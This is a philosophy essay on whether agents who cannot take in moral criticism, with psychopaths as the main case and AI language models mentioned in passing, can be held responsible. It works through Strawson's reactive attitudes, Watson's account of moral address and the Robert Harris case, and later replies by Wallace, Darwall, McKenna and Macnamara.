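# Whether agents that cannot be morally reached by criticism can be held responsible

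## Holding to account and managing: Strawson's distinction

Someone is morally responsible if others can properly praise or blame them for what they do. Most adults are morally responsible. Infants are not, and neither are people with severe delusions, at least for acts that result from the delusions. Philosophers disagree about an agent who has goals, knows the facts and acts on both, but cannot take in moral criticism. When told that an act was cruel, this "unreachable agent" hears the words and may notice that the speaker is annoyed, but finds no reason to stop in what was said. Psychopathy is the human example that philosophers discuss most, and trained AI systems, such as language models, now raise the same question of whether other people can hold an unreachable agent responsible or can only manage what it does.

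Much of the debate starts from *Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. It contrasts two ways of relating to a person. We can take part in a human relationship with them, which includes being open to resenting them, or we can look at them as something to understand and control. The lecture's official subject is determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes settle everything that happens, and whether blame could survive if it were true. But as Hieronymi (2020) observes in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, the lecture's main legacy has been the notion of "reactive attitudes", while its central argument about determinism has had little attention. Determinism hardly matters for agents that criticism cannot reach, either. The important question for them is where Strawson drew the line between people one can resent and people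 one can only handle, and why.

### Reactive attitudes and the demand behind them

Strawson starts from what he calls a commonplace, that people care a great deal about the attitudes that other people's actions reveal. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident while trying to help you or out of contemptuous disregard for you, but you will resent them only in the second case. Likewise, you feel grateful for a benefit that somebody meant you to have, but not for one that was a by-product of some other plan. Sometimes the attitude is nearly the whole injury, as with a deliberate snub.

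Resentment, gratitude, indignation, guilt, forgiveness and hurt feelings are reactive attitudes. They respond to the quality of a person's will, meaning the regard, disregard or malice towards others that an act expresses. Strawson never defined the class more strictly than that. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to get a strict definition from him, and reports in *Accountability (II)* (2008) that it did not seem to Strawson to matter whether there was one.

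These feelings rest on a demand that others show some goodwill, or at least no active ill will. How much people expect depends on the relationship. Strawson writes, "The making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes". To demand goodwill of someone is to be ready to resent them for withholding it, not to ask for it first and then grow angry when it does not come. The demand does not have to be spoken.

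The attitudes come in three forms. Suppose a thief steals cash from a worker's locker. Her resentment of him is the personal form. A colleague who lost nothing is indignant on her behalf, which Strawson calls the vicarious form. He thinks an attitude qualifies as "moral" because we can feel it on behalf of other people. If the thief feels guilty, he has the self-directed form, because he makes the same demand of himself, for her sake, that she and her colleague make of him.

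Strawson held that resentment, indignation on behalf of others, and guilt belong together in human beings. He imagines a man who resents every slight to himself but never minds a slight to anyone else, and calls him a "moral solipsist", barely conceivable. Anyone who had one or two of these attitudes fully developed, with no trace of the rest, would be "a moral idiot or a saint". This is a claim about human psychology, and he offers no evidence for it beyond its plausibility. It deserves some suspicion here, because an agent that criticism cannot morally reach might be quick to resent but incapable of guilt.

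On Strawson's account, to ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that others could properly resent the attitude one showed, and partly to repudiate that attitude for the future. To forgive is to accept the repudiation and give up the resentment. An agent who cannot see what was wrong with the attitude can repudiate it only in words, so resentment towards that agent cannot end in the ordinary way, through forgiveness.

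### Excuses and exemptions

Two sorts of plea can take resentment away. Commentators call them excuses and exemptions, though the lecture itself uses neither word as a label.

An excuse concerns the act. Strawson's examples include "He didn't mean to", "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". Someone who offers an excuse asks the injured person to see the injury differently without changing their view of the agent. The man who trod on your hand because somebody shoved him did not lack regard for you, so he met the demand for goodwill, and you would still resent him if he did it on purpose tomorrow. Offering and accepting excuses is part of ordinary life between responsible people.

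Exemptions concern the agent, and Strawson sorts them into two groups. The first covers normal people in abnormal circumstances. It includes pleas such as "He wasn't himself" and "He has been under very great strain recently", and also post-hypnotic suggestion. Strawson passes over these quickly, remarking that we feel less resentment towards a person for what he did when he was not himself. The second, more important group includes "He's only a child", "He's a hopeless schizophrenic" (the language is that of 1962), "His mind has been systematically perverted" and "That's purely compulsive behaviour on his part". Someone who offers one of these pleas is asking the injured person to stop making the demand for goodwill of this agent, or to make much less of it, for as long as the condition lasts.

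Abnormality or immaturity cannot be what exempts a child, a man with delusions and a man acting under compulsion, because an exceptionally spiteful person is also abnormal and nobody exempts him for that. Russell presses this objection in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, arguing that Strawson conflates abnormality and immaturity with incapacity and says very little about which capacities matter. Russell finds only scattered hints: a sense of reality, an ability to reason with others, conscious purposes, and a moral sense or susceptibility to the reactive attitudes.

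The criticism is fair, although the lecture contains a general formula. Strawson writes that we take the objective view of someone when we see him as incapacitated, in some or all respects, for ordinary relationships between persons. This specifies the kind of incapacity but not how severe it must be. The severity matters because many people who are bad at relationships are still held responsible for what they do.

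### Someone to manage or cure

Exemptions invite what Strawson calls the objective attitude. To take this attitude towards a person is to see them as an object of social policy or a subject for treatment, as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", or perhaps simply avoided. The attitude can include fear, repulsion, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, anger or the love that two adults feel for each other.

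Strawson holds that if you see someone wholly as a person to be managed, you can fight them, talk to them and even negotiate with them, but you cannot quarrel or reason with them. At most you can pretend to. Negotiation counts as management because a negotiator can get a long way with threats and offers, which work even on people who have no interest in what is right. Reasoning with someone, in Strawson's sense, presupposes that they could come to see that you have a point.

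Strawson lists ways of seeing a person that inhibit indignation. We may see him as someone whose picture of the world is an insane delusion, or whose behaviour makes sense only in terms of unconscious purposes. Strawson adds, with a "perhaps", someone who is impervious to guilt and the other self-directed attitudes, "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense". This last case bears directly on the unreachable agent. Strawson holds that, to the extent that we see an agent in any of these ways, we do not see him as a morally responsible agent or as a member of the moral community.

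Strawson says little else about the case in the lecture, and grouping this agent with the deluded man is misleading. A deluded man who attacks a neighbour he takes for an assassin does not know what he is doing, so his act does not show the contempt for the neighbour that it seems to show. A person without moral sense may know whom he is hurting and how much, and his apparent indifference may be real. Strawson therefore cannot exempt him on the ground that he misunderstands the facts. The exemption has to rest entirely on the claim that such a person is unfit for the relationships in which resentment has a place.

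The test also concerns whether a person can feel guilt and remorse. Someone who cannot may still be able to understand moral reasons, but the lecture does not distinguish the two abilities. Later writers have tended to speak instead of moral competence, the capacity to recognise moral reasons and be moved by them. This leaves open whether someone could have that capacity and never feel guilty.

Strawson also moves between saying what people do and saying what they should do. He writes that seeing someone as deranged "tends" to inhibit resentment, "at least in the civilized". A few pages later, according to him, civilised people judge that it should. He gives no separate argument that blaming an unreachable agent would be a mistake and not merely unusual.

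Strawson knew that his contrast was crude, and he named some cases that straddle it. Parents cannot take purely one attitude or the other toward a young child. The child is not yet capable of holding the full range of moral attitudes or of being their proper object, but it is becoming capable of both. So parents compromise, and they shift steadily toward holding the child to account. They scold the child partly as training and partly in earnest, and there is no definite moment when one gives way to the other. Punishing a child, Strawson says, is both like and unlike punishing an adult. His other case is the psychoanalyst, who suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient in order to make such suspension less necessary. In both examples, management serves a relationship that is still to come, so they give no guidance on an agent who will never be able to enter one.

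### Why deterrence is the wrong kind of basis

Strawson set up his lecture as a dispute between two parties. The "optimists" think that blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because these practices regulate behaviour in socially desirable ways. The "pessimists" reply that guilt and desert need more than good effects. Strawson has the pessimist say that such effects are not a sufficient basis for the practices, "not even the right sort of basis". By the end of the lecture, he accepts this complaint but rejects the pessimist's remedy, a freedom that would require determinism to be false.

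Bennett sets out the strengths of the optimist's view using a version by the philosopher Moritz Schlick. On this theory, blame puts pressure on a person by giving them a thought of the form "if I do that, something bad will probably happen to me", which may change what they decide next time. The theory also explains who is exempt. Bennett describes a murderer whose brain tumour had a crucial role in the killing and who will become mild and law-abiding once surgeons remove it. Threats would almost certainly not have stopped him, so there is no point in applying moral pressure to him. The same goes for infants and people under torture. Bennett grants that Schlick draws the line between those who are accountable and those who are not in about the right place.

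His objection is that a theory can draw the line in the right place and still misdescribe what it separates. Blame involves something like hostility towards its object, whereas someone who applies moral pressure as a technique may have to act angry but can feel cheerful while doing it. The problem is clearer with gratitude. If we should replace resentment with whatever treatment produces the best behaviour, then we should also replace gratitude with techniques for encouraging repeat favours, which hardly anyone who recommends the first change would accept.

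Strawson's further reason is that indignation, though it withdraws some goodwill from an offender, still treats him as a member of the moral community who has broken its demands. This is why an offender can sometimes accept punishment as his due, without the resentment he would feel at any other injury. A policy of control leaves no room for this acceptance. When the optimists describe punishment wholly as an instrument, they describe offenders as if they were beyond reasoning with. Strawson also doubted that this description could be limited to offenders. If it fits them, he thought, it fits everyone, and the policy could then be recommended only to the authorities.

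Effects still matter. Strawson says that the optimist is right to stress them and would have the correct view if he modified it radically enough. McGeer (2014) even reads Strawson's position as "avowedly consequentialist". For Strawson, the optimist's mistake is to forget that our practices express our attitudes as well as serving our purposes.

Strawson puts policy, treatment, training and control together on the objective side, and his vocabulary does not capture how they differ for those who undergo them. The difference matters for agents who cannot take criticism but can weigh the consequences of their actions.

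### Three thieves

Three warehouse workers have each been stealing cash from a colleague's locker, and their manager talks to all of them about it. The first, the persuaded thief, listens to what the losses have meant for the colleague, sees that he has treated her wages as his own, and stops. The second, the watched thief, hears the same speech but keeps stealing until the manager puts a camera above the lockers. The third, the treated thief, keeps stealing despite the speech and the camera, and stops only after a course of medication takes away the urge to steal.

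The colleague's money is now equally safe from all three thieves, but each was stopped in a different way. The manager reached the persuaded thief by moral address, which means that she made a moral demand he was meant to recognise and answer. He responded with uptake, which means that he grasped the criticism as a moral reason and acted on it as one. Deterrence stopped the watched thief. It changes what an agent does by adding a penalty to consider, but it leaves the agent's values unchanged, so if the camera breaks, he has no reason left not to steal. Modification stopped the treated thief. It changes the agent without giving him any reason, so he may never steal from the locker again and still not have learned why he shouldn't.

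Whether we are holding someone to account or managing him depends on how we influence him, not on whether we use words or some other means. If the persuaded thief had stopped because he could not bear the manager's frown, her speech would have worked on him much as the camera worked on the watched thief. People often use moral language as a threat. Treatment, on the other hand, may clear someone's head so that he can respond to reasons afterwards, which is roughly what Strawson's psychoanalyst aims for.

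The story leaves open whether the two thieves who were not persuaded are reachable. The watched thief, for example, could have either of two histories. In the first, he understands quite well that his colleague has a claim to her money. He would make the same claim if somebody robbed him, and he feels a little ashamed on the way home, but he wants the cash more, so he refuses the criticism. In the second, he is unable to take the criticism up. He can accurately repeat what he is told about her claim, but he does not see what it has to do with him. In both histories he steals when nobody is looking and stops when somebody is, but he is an unreachable agent only in the second.

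The case of the treated thief needs the same care. Bennett's murderer could not have stopped himself, but as described, he could still understand what he did and be horrified by it. If he is exempt, it is because he lacked control, and criticism may still reach him. So an agent who needs treatment may be reachable by criticism, and there may be no treatment for an agent who is not.

### The argument from address

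With these terms in hand, the case for only managing an unreachable agent takes four steps.

1. To hold someone responsible is to address a moral demand to them.
2. Addressing a demand makes sense only if the addressee is capable of uptake.
3. This agent is not capable of uptake.
4. So nobody can properly hold this agent responsible, and others may only manage it.

Strawson's 1962 lecture provides a basis for the argument but does not quite state it. He linked responsibility to a demand, and the requirement that the demand be addressed to someone who can understand it was added later. According to *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (McKenna, 1998), the philosopher Gary Watson introduced moral address to try to strengthen an account of moral agency that looked incomplete.

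The addition is substantive. If making a demand is just being prone to resentment, as Strawson said, then a person can make it silently, or make it of someone who will never hear of it. Bennett's examples are anger at an unidentified thief and gratitude to a benefactor who has died. If these are proper responses, then holding someone responsible cannot always involve communicating with them. A defender of the first step has to say that the anger is addressed to the thief in the weaker sense that it expresses what one would say to him if one could.

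Bennett noticed a weakness in Strawson's reason for exempting people who cannot enter into ordinary relationships. If resentment made sense only inside an existing relationship, then "he is a stranger to me" would be as good a plea as "he is deranged", and a stranger who robs you is plainly not exempt. Bennett's repair is to treat reactive attitudes as pointing forward. My resentment of a stranger prepares me for a confrontation that is possible, even if it never takes place. Resentment towards an unreachable agent, who is incapable of ordinary relationships, prepares for a confrontation that could not happen. This gives the second step a rationale that the lecture lacks. But the rationale depends on a view of what resentment is for, so it need not persuade somebody who thinks that resentment is simply the right response to ill will.

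The third step is about particular agents, and evidence of some kind has to settle it. It may also be a matter of degree. Strawson wrote "to that extent", and an agent might take up criticism about cruelty but not about fairness.

The last step goes beyond what the others support. Even if we cannot properly blame an agent, there may be ways of relating to it other than managing it. To conclude that we may *only* manage it, we must assume that the participant attitude and the objective attitude are the only options, and Strawson's remarks on children suggest that they are not. Management is also not reserved for exempt agents. On Bennett's reading, blame is sometimes permissible and never compulsory, so the manager could have skipped the speech and fitted the camera for all three thieves without making any mistake about whether they were responsible. An unreachable agent would differ in that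 the manager could not properly choose to blame it instead.

### What the later Strawson rests responsibility on

The first step, which makes responsibility a matter of addressing demands, looks most like Strawson's own view if one reads nothing he wrote after his 1962 lecture. He returned to the subject over the following decades, mostly in short replies to critics, and *Taking the Straight Path* (De Mesel 2022) brings this little-known material together. In the lecture, Strawson had argued that determinism would not mean that everyone was ignorant, deranged or without moral sense, and so would give no ground for dropping resentment. In 1995 the philosopher Rajendra Prasad objected that this proves nothing unless the familiar excuses and exemptions are the only things that can defeat blame, which is the very point at issue. Strawson agreed, called his old argument either invalid or question-begging,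 and set out directly what it takes to act freely and responsibly.

De Mesel counts six conditions: the agent was under no overwhelming compulsion, had the material and mental resources to act otherwise, had the opportunity to do so, knew what he was doing, was aware of other possibilities, and chose in light of his beliefs, attitudes and preferences. The list does not mention resentment, a demand, or anyone to whom a demand is addressed.

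De Mesel explains how this fits the lecture by separating two questions. The first is how the concept of responsibility works, meaning what has to be true of someone for it to apply, and the list answers it. The second is why human beings have the concept, and the reactive attitudes help answer it. We have the concept because we care about the good or ill will in what people do, and resentment and gratitude express that concern. The idea of quality of will connects the two answers. Compulsion and ignorance matter to responsibility because they bear on whether an act shows good will, ill will or indifference. De Mesel sees a change of emphasis here and no major change of view. That seems right about determinism, but the change of emphasis has larger consequences for the question of the unreachable agent.

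Suppose the watched thief cannot understand the criticism. Nobody forces him, he has every opportunity to leave the locker alone, he knows that the money is hers, and he chooses to take it in light of what he wants. He passes every test on the list except possibly the requirement that he have the *mental resources* to do otherwise. Strawson's example of a mental resource is sufficient intelligence, which the thief has. De Mesel roughly matches the mental-resources condition to the exemptions for children and the mentally ill. The passage leaves open whether a moral sense counts as a mental resource, but if it does, the thief is exempt, just as he was in Strawson's 1962 account.

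Another of Strawson's late remarks points the other way. Suppose we say that a man who refused to help could easily have done so, and someone replies that it simply was not in his nature. Strawson thought this reply would tend to reinforce our moral judgement rather than make us withdraw it. This is in tension with the lecture, where a person wholly without moral sense falls outside the moral community. A callous nature counts against the man who refuses help, yet a complete absence of moral sense is supposed to exempt a person from blame. The two remarks are consistent only if having a bad character differs in kind from lacking a capacity, and if we can tell which is true of a given person. Strawson did not explain how we could tell.

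So citing him is not enough to support the first step of the argument. A reader of his later work could drop that step and ask instead whether an unreachable agent's acts can show ill will.

### Reasons that lie in the person who takes the stance

Strawson also said that the objective attitude is a resource we can use even with perfectly normal people. The choice between blaming someone and managing them therefore doesn't depend only on facts about them, as it has seemed to so far. We can take the objective attitude as a refuge from "the strains of involvement", as an aid to policy, or out of curiosity, but we can't keep it up for long.

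Bagnoli (2021), in *The objective stance and the boundary problem*, builds on that remark. She separates reasons for taking the stance that concern its recipient from those that concern the person taking it. The textbook cases involve reasons of the first kind, such as that it would be unfair to blame a man for what he could not control, or cruel to punish someone who will feel the pain but not connect it with anything he did. Reasons of the second kind have nothing to do with the recipient's capacities. A woman may come to see an abusive partner as a bundle of impulses to get free of him. Someone may keep a difficult acquaintance at a distance before any harm is done, or turn cold towards a friend in revenge. A government may treat its opponents, or migrants at its border, as a problem to handle to avoid having to answer them.

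Some of these reasons are good. Bagnoli argues that taking the stance always has moral weight, because one party does it to another without asking, and it takes away the other's standing as someone to argue with. She thinks this is disempowering even when it is justified.

The distinction bears on the third step of the argument, the claim that a given agent is not capable of uptake. Whoever makes that claim may have an interest in it. If the warehouse manager dislikes hard conversations, it will suit her to decide that talking to the watched thief is useless and to order the camera. She may be right about him, but her reluctance isn't evidence for her view. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) takes a more radical position, pointing to philosophers from marginalised fields who challenge Strawson's exemptions and the whole practice of making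 responsibility depend on a list of capacities.

Bagnoli adds that withholding blame can help produce the incapacity that is supposed to justify withholding it. Adults everywhere show children resentment and approval before the children can understand the norms behind them, and this is one of the ways children come to understand those norms. An adult to whom no one showed either would lose the same chance to learn, and Bagnoli extends the point to some adults with emotional or cognitive impairments. She argues from how moral learning seems to work and presents no data on how often it succeeds. Her argument also does not apply to an agent whom no amount of criticism would change. But someone who cannot yet learn from criticism may look exactly like someone who never will, and people who have stopped addressing him will not find out which he is. He also cannot easily correct their verdict himself.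 He can resent how they treat him, but Bagnoli notes that once they have placed him outside the moral community, they no longer count his resentment as a complaint they must answer.

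## The view that blame needs someone who can answer it

Bagnoli's warning is about people whom others give up on too soon. Suppose instead that an agent really cannot take in moral criticism, however patiently someone explains it. Many philosophers think that blaming this agent would be misplaced as well as useless. Gary Watson gave this view its best-known form in a 1987 essay, "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil", which later appeared in French as *La responsabilité et les limites du mal* (2012). Watson found Strawson's theory attractive, but thought it did not explain why anybody is exempt from blame.

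### Resentment as the start of a message

Strawson's idea that people resent the ill will or indifference in an act explains excuses but not exemptions. As Watson points out, a child can be spiteful, a man with a psychosis can be hostile, and a sociopath can be indifferent to the people he hurts. If ill will were enough for resentment, nobody would have a reason to exempt them. Some of Strawson's rivals would say that such agents are exempt because earlier causes determined what they did, and others that blaming them has no useful effect, but Strawson wrote his lecture to avoid both answers.

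Watson proposes instead that resentment is an "incipient" form of communication. It expresses a demand for reasonable regard, most directly through a complaint to the person who fell short. A demand makes sense only if the other person can understand it. A very young child has no clear idea that other people are real. Later he may understand what it is to hurt someone's body but not their feelings, and later still he may understand both but not know what would justify either. Anyone who fully resents him is making a demand whose terms he does not understand.

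On this view, whether blame is appropriate does not depend on its effects. Watson grants that showing resentment to a child often does some good, but the child cannot understand it as a demand, even if it stops him from biting his sister. An obstinate adult may understand a complaint perfectly and ignore it, and the complaint is still appropriate although it achieves nothing. So when Watson says that there is no point in blaming some agents, he means that they cannot understand blame as a demand, whereas Schlick meant that pressure will not change their behaviour.

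Watson also separates blaming someone from finding fault with him. A person could coolly list someone's vices without responding to him. An agent exempt from blame may therefore still be cruel. Watson later used a similar contrast to divide responsibility into two kinds.

It is hard to say how much understanding a demand requires. It cannot require compliance, because resentment only arises when somebody flouts a demand. But it must require some understanding, because nobody can flout a demand he does not understand. The philosopher Lawrence Stern, whom Watson quotes, asked for something in between. Stern wrote that when we disapprove of someone morally, we normally believe that he shares the principles behind our disapproval or could come to share them. The worst people may not meet even this condition.

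### Robert Harris

Watson tests the idea on a real murderer, Robert Harris, quoting a journalist's account at length. On 5 July 1978, in California, Harris, 25, and his brother Daniel, 18, wanted a car for a bank robbery. They took one from John Mayeski and Michael Baker, sixteen-year-old friends who were eating lunch in it. Harris promised not to hurt them, then shot them both after they turned to leave. About fifteen minutes later he was eating what remained of their hamburgers. He told Daniel, who felt sick, that it would be funny to dress up as policemen and break the news to the parents. Other prisoners on death row planned a party for the day of his execution. Harris told a sister who visited him in prison that he'd had his chance, had taken the road to hell and had nothing more to say.

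Nobody seems a better candidate for blame than Harris. But Stern described the reactive attitudes as invitations to dialogue, and Harris would have answered such an invitation with silence or contempt. If blame makes sense only where dialogue is possible, then somebody who becomes evil enough escapes blame, which is absurd.

Watson replies that dialogue is only one kind of communication. By refusing to talk, Harris communicates that he rejects the moral community and declares himself an outlaw. A small child fails to understand what others ask of him, but Harris has inverted moral concern, and his coldness makes people more indignant. Watson concludes that a theory of moral address must not require the person addressed to belong to the moral community or to be open to dialogue. Blaming someone like Harris means denouncing him without hope of an adequate reply.

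This rescue gives up more than it may seem to, because uptake involves responding to a criticism as well as grasping it. Watson counts Harris as able to grasp criticism, but grants that Harris apparently lacked the capacity for friendship, sympathy and sensitivity to moral considerations. Watson is reluctant to exempt him on that basis, because everyone who is evil in the same way would then be exempt too. If the incapacity was complete, Harris was an unreachable agent, and Watson's revised condition does not exempt him.

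The journalist's account does not settle whether Harris could take moral criticism. The joke about the policemen shows that he knew the parents would suffer, but the watched thief also knows that his colleague will miss her money, and he cannot take criticism. The remark about the road to hell is better evidence, since Harris seems to be judging himself in moral terms, though it comes second-hand from his sister.

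The account then turns to Harris's childhood, and most readers' reactions change. He was born prematurely, hours after his father kicked his pregnant mother. She came to hate the boy and pushed him away whenever he tried to touch her. At ten he cried and cried when Bambi's mother died. At fourteen he went to a federal youth prison for stealing a car, and his sister says that inmates there raped him several times. This history doesn't make him less cruel, but Watson thinks it leaves people ambivalent, because they see him as both a victim and someone who makes victims of others. They may also suspect that they would have turned out no better in his place, and feel less entitled to condemn him.

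The idea of address does not explain this change. Holton objects in his lecture notes *Free Will XI* that whether we can communicate with someone depends on how he is now, and that how he came to be that way seems irrelevant. Watson had already noticed the difficulty. He writes that we had ample evidence of Harris's incapacity before we heard about his childhood, and it did not soften our reaction. People seem to soften out of sympathy and doubt about their own right to judge. Both are compatible with the view that someone could properly blame Harris.

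### Fairness, authority and conversation

Watson's essay leaves open what kind of mistake it is to blame someone who cannot understand. People talk to infants and swear at cars, and nobody thinks this is wrong. Three later philosophers give different explanations of the mistake, which lead to different conclusions about hard cases.

R. Jay Wallace argues that such blame is unfair. In *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence* (2024), he recalls that his 1994 book, *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments*, equated holding people accountable with being disposed to resentment, indignation or guilt when they violate moral expectations. He also held in the 1994 book that these attitudes dispose people to impose sanctions, from avoidance and reproach up to punishment. Holding someone to a demand therefore exposes them to something unpleasant if they breach it. Wallace argued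 that this is fair only if they have the power to grasp the moral reasons behind the demand and to govern their conduct by them. A person can have these powers without using them on a given day, just as a sleeping pianist still has the ability to play.

An obvious reply is that the watched thief has a fair chance to avoid sanctions even if he cannot grasp any moral reason. He only has to leave the locker alone, and he does once there is a camera. Wallace has to answer that the manager is demanding more than honest behaviour. She is asking the thief to respect his colleague's claim to her wages, and he does not do that if he leaves them alone only out of fear. If he is unable to respect that claim, she is sanctioning him for failing to do something he could not do. Hieronymi's deeper objection is that a correct judgement about someone's ill will cannot be unfair to him, however much it hurts.

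Wallace now denies that anger always includes a wish to harm its target, but he still thinks that blame is aversive, causes friction between people and gives them power over each other. He therefore asks whether such pressure gives people the wrong kind of reason to behave well. He answers that, within a process of apology and repair, friction turns the wrongdoer's attention back to the moral reasons he disregarded. This answer doesn't work for someone who cannot see those reasons, because only the pressure remains. So Wallace's newer account still supports the exemption, although he does not draw that conclusion in the draft.

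Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), starts from the authority that people claim when they make demands. If someone is standing on your foot, you could point out that he could stop some of the pain in the world. He might agree and move, as he would to relieve anybody's pain. Or you could tell him to get off, which gives him a reason that depends on your right to demand it. Darwall thinks that blame always involves a demand of the second kind, and that someone who resents a wrong wants the wrongdoer to acknowledge it, rather than wanting revenge.

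Darwall holds that someone can recognise your right to make a demand only if he can make the same demand of himself. If he sees only your power to hurt him, he will obey while you are watching but has no reason to obey afterwards. If he accepts the demand as valid, he thinks he ought to comply even when he is alone. He is then already holding himself to it, and he feels guilty if he fails. Blaming an agent who could never hold himself to a demand presupposes something false, like asking a man to keep a promise he did not make. This is a mistake even if the agent does not mind being blamed.

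The argument depends on blame being a demand, but not everyone who sees blame as a form of address agrees. David Shoemaker holds that it is also an invitation to feel what the victim feels. Coleen Macnamara, in *Taking Demands Out of Blame*, argues against the demand account altogether. Gratitude is a reactive attitude too, and a person who thanks you is not demanding anything. If blame were a different form of address, Darwall would have to show that whoever it addresses must still be capable of guilt.

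Michael McKenna, in *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), compares responsibility to a conversation. An act can mean something about how much the agent cares for others. Someone who blames him responds to that meaning, and he can then reply by apologising, explaining or defending himself. When the persuaded thief took his colleague's wages, he in effect told her that she did not count. The manager's speech was a response to that message, and the thief replied by stopping.

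To open a conversation, though, one has to know the language. A tourist who repeats syllables that happen to form an insult has not insulted anyone. Similarly, McKenna thinks an agent without moral competence cannot give his acts the meaning that blame responds to. On this view, as Macnamara explains in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, blaming such an agent always misrepresents him as having shown the relevant kind of ill will. This is a stronger claim than Wallace's or Darwall's, because it implies that there is nothing to resent. It is also easier to doubt, because a thief, unlike the tourist, may know exactly what he is doing and to whom, and his indifference looks real whether or not he knows any moral language.

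### Resentment that nobody hears

People often blame others without telling them, which is odd if blame is communication. Moskalik (2016), in *Blaming Appropriately*, imagines a neighbour whose parties have kept her awake for three nights. On the next night she sits at home resenting him and plans to talk to him the following day, when she is calmer. She already blames him, though she has not told him so. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon concludes that only *expressions* of blame are communication. Expressing blame to someone who cannot appreciate its force may be pointless, but blaming him silently need not be inappropriate.

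Watson's word "incipient" suits Moskalik's case, since her resentment may well lead to a conversation. It fits less well when someone means never to voice a grudge. Macnamara finds the word a weak defence without an account of what it means, and she supplies one. Communicating involves having a message and sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it is still in the garage, because it represents people as staying off the lawn and its function is to get them to do so. She thinks resentment is a message in this sense even when nobody sends it. It represents someone as having done wrong, and its function is to get that person to recognise the wrong by feeling guilty.

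Macnamara takes her definition of a feeling's function from the philosophy of biology. An effect is a function of a thing if earlier things of its kind often had that effect, and if this helps to explain why such things still exist. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and kept their owners alive. Likewise, she argues, people's resentment used to show in their faces and often made wrongdoers feel guilty. Guilt led them to apologize and make amends, which held communities together. Children who grew up in those communities came to care about morality, which made them prone to resentment. So resentment exists today partly because it used to produce guilt.

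The evidence for this story is thin. Macnamara cites research suggesting that emotions such as fear and anger have typical facial expressions, which produce emotions in onlookers, but she acknowledges that nobody has shown that resentful faces produce guilt. One of the findings she cites is awkward for her account, since angry faces tend to produce fear. If resentment has survived because it frightened people into behaving, then its function is closer to that of the camera above the lockers, and it could work on an agent who cannot feel guilt. Macnamara concedes something close to this in a footnote, where she writes that a critic might say resentment seeks some response that requires no moral competence. She regards this as one of the most promising objections left.

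She also thinks that resentment has a second audience. Like an open letter, it is addressed to one person but meant for everyone to read, so it also serves to get other people to join in the condemnation. The victim of an unreachable agent could still persuade those other people. Macnamara answers that blaming someone is a way of holding *him* responsible, so it cannot be addressed only to bystanders. Anyone who sees blame chiefly as protest will disagree.

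Miranda Fricker takes a more relaxed approach in *What's the Point of Blame* (2017). She treats blame communicated to a wrongdoer as the basic case and other kinds as derived from it, provided that they keep some trace of its purpose. Silent resentment then needs no special theory. But this makes it harder to defend exempting agents whom criticism cannot reach, because blaming them might be another derived case. Defenders of the exemption would have to explain why blame that need not be communicated still requires a target who could understand it.

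Wallace's argument is the weakest when resentment is unspoken. Moskalik's neighbour suffers nothing while she sits and fumes, so it is hard to see how her resentment could be unfair to him, unless being ready to treat him badly already burdens him. Darwall can say that someone who resents silently still claims the right to make a demand. McKenna's argument does not depend on whether anybody speaks, because a victim can be wrong about what an unreachable agent's act meant even if she keeps her resentment to herself.

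### Blaming the dead

People also blame the dead, which is harder to explain than unvoiced blame of the living. A neighbour could still hear a complaint, but the slaveholders of the American South cannot, and few people think it a mistake to blame them. Macnamara accepts that her view makes the dead ineligible for blame, since they cannot give uptake, and that blaming them therefore goes wrong. But she notes that blame is about the past as well as the future. It accurately represents the slaveholders as having shown ill will, and she suspects this is why blaming them seems fine. She adds that intuitions about such unusual cases deserve less trust.

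The reply helps her opponents. If blaming the dead seems proper because the blame is accurate about what they did, then blaming an unreachable agent might be proper for the same reason, so long as his ill will was real. To block this, she would have to say that the slaveholder's ill will was of the right kind because he was morally competent when he acted. But then whether blame is proper would depend on what he could understand at the time, rather than on whether he can receive a message now.

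A variation on the persuaded thief shows that the two conditions differ. Suppose he takes the money one evening and has a stroke that night, which leaves him unable to follow moral criticism. If blame needs someone who can answer it now, he is exempt from blame for a theft he committed with a clear head. That seems wrong, even though lecturing him in hospital would be cruel and futile. The requirement is more plausible if it applies to the agent at the time he acts.

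Wallace, Darwall and McKenna can all put it that way. It was fair to expect the slaveholder to respect other people, since he had the power to do it, and his death does not make the expectation unfair. He could have demanded it of himself. His acts had a meaning that people can respond to long afterwards, although he will not reply. But the simplest version of the address view fails, because it holds that blame needs someone who can take the message in.

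### Someone who understands and refuses

The philosopher Matthew Talbert offers a different case, in which the wrongdoer is alive and competent but blame is hopeless. Prisoners in a Nazi concentration camp surely condemned the guards who were murdering their friends, and their condemnation still had a point even though it failed to move the guards. A last-minute change of heart was perhaps possible, but Talbert finds it strange to suppose that this remote possibility made the blame appropriate. If it didn't, he argues, blame can also be appropriate when the wrongdoer cannot recognize and respond to it.

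Watson answered in a 2011 essay, "The Trouble with Psychopaths", that the guards differ in kind from people who lack the capacity altogether. A Nazi or a member of the Mafia occasionally returns to morality, which he can do because he never wholly lost it. He still cared about some people and values, and somebody or something revived and extended that concern. Watson assumes that a psychopath has no such concern to revive.

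This marks a difference but doesn't explain why it should matter to blame. Macnamara tries to explain why with an example from J. L. Austin. If you promise a donkey a carrot, the promise goes wrong whether or not the donkey gets the carrot, because you cannot make promises to a donkey. Blaming an agent incapable of uptake goes wrong in the same way. The camp guard, by contrast, is eligible for the role of the person blamed but performs it badly, like a bridegroom who makes his vows and breaks them.

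The comparison is clear, but everybody already accepts that donkeys can't be promisees, whereas Talbert disputes that someone must be capable of uptake to be open to blame. Macnamara concedes that a full defence would need a theory of what makes someone eligible for a role, and her appeal to function does not supply one. She herself remarks that a stapler exists to fasten paper but can also be used to prop a door open, so a thing's function does not show that other uses of it are mistaken.

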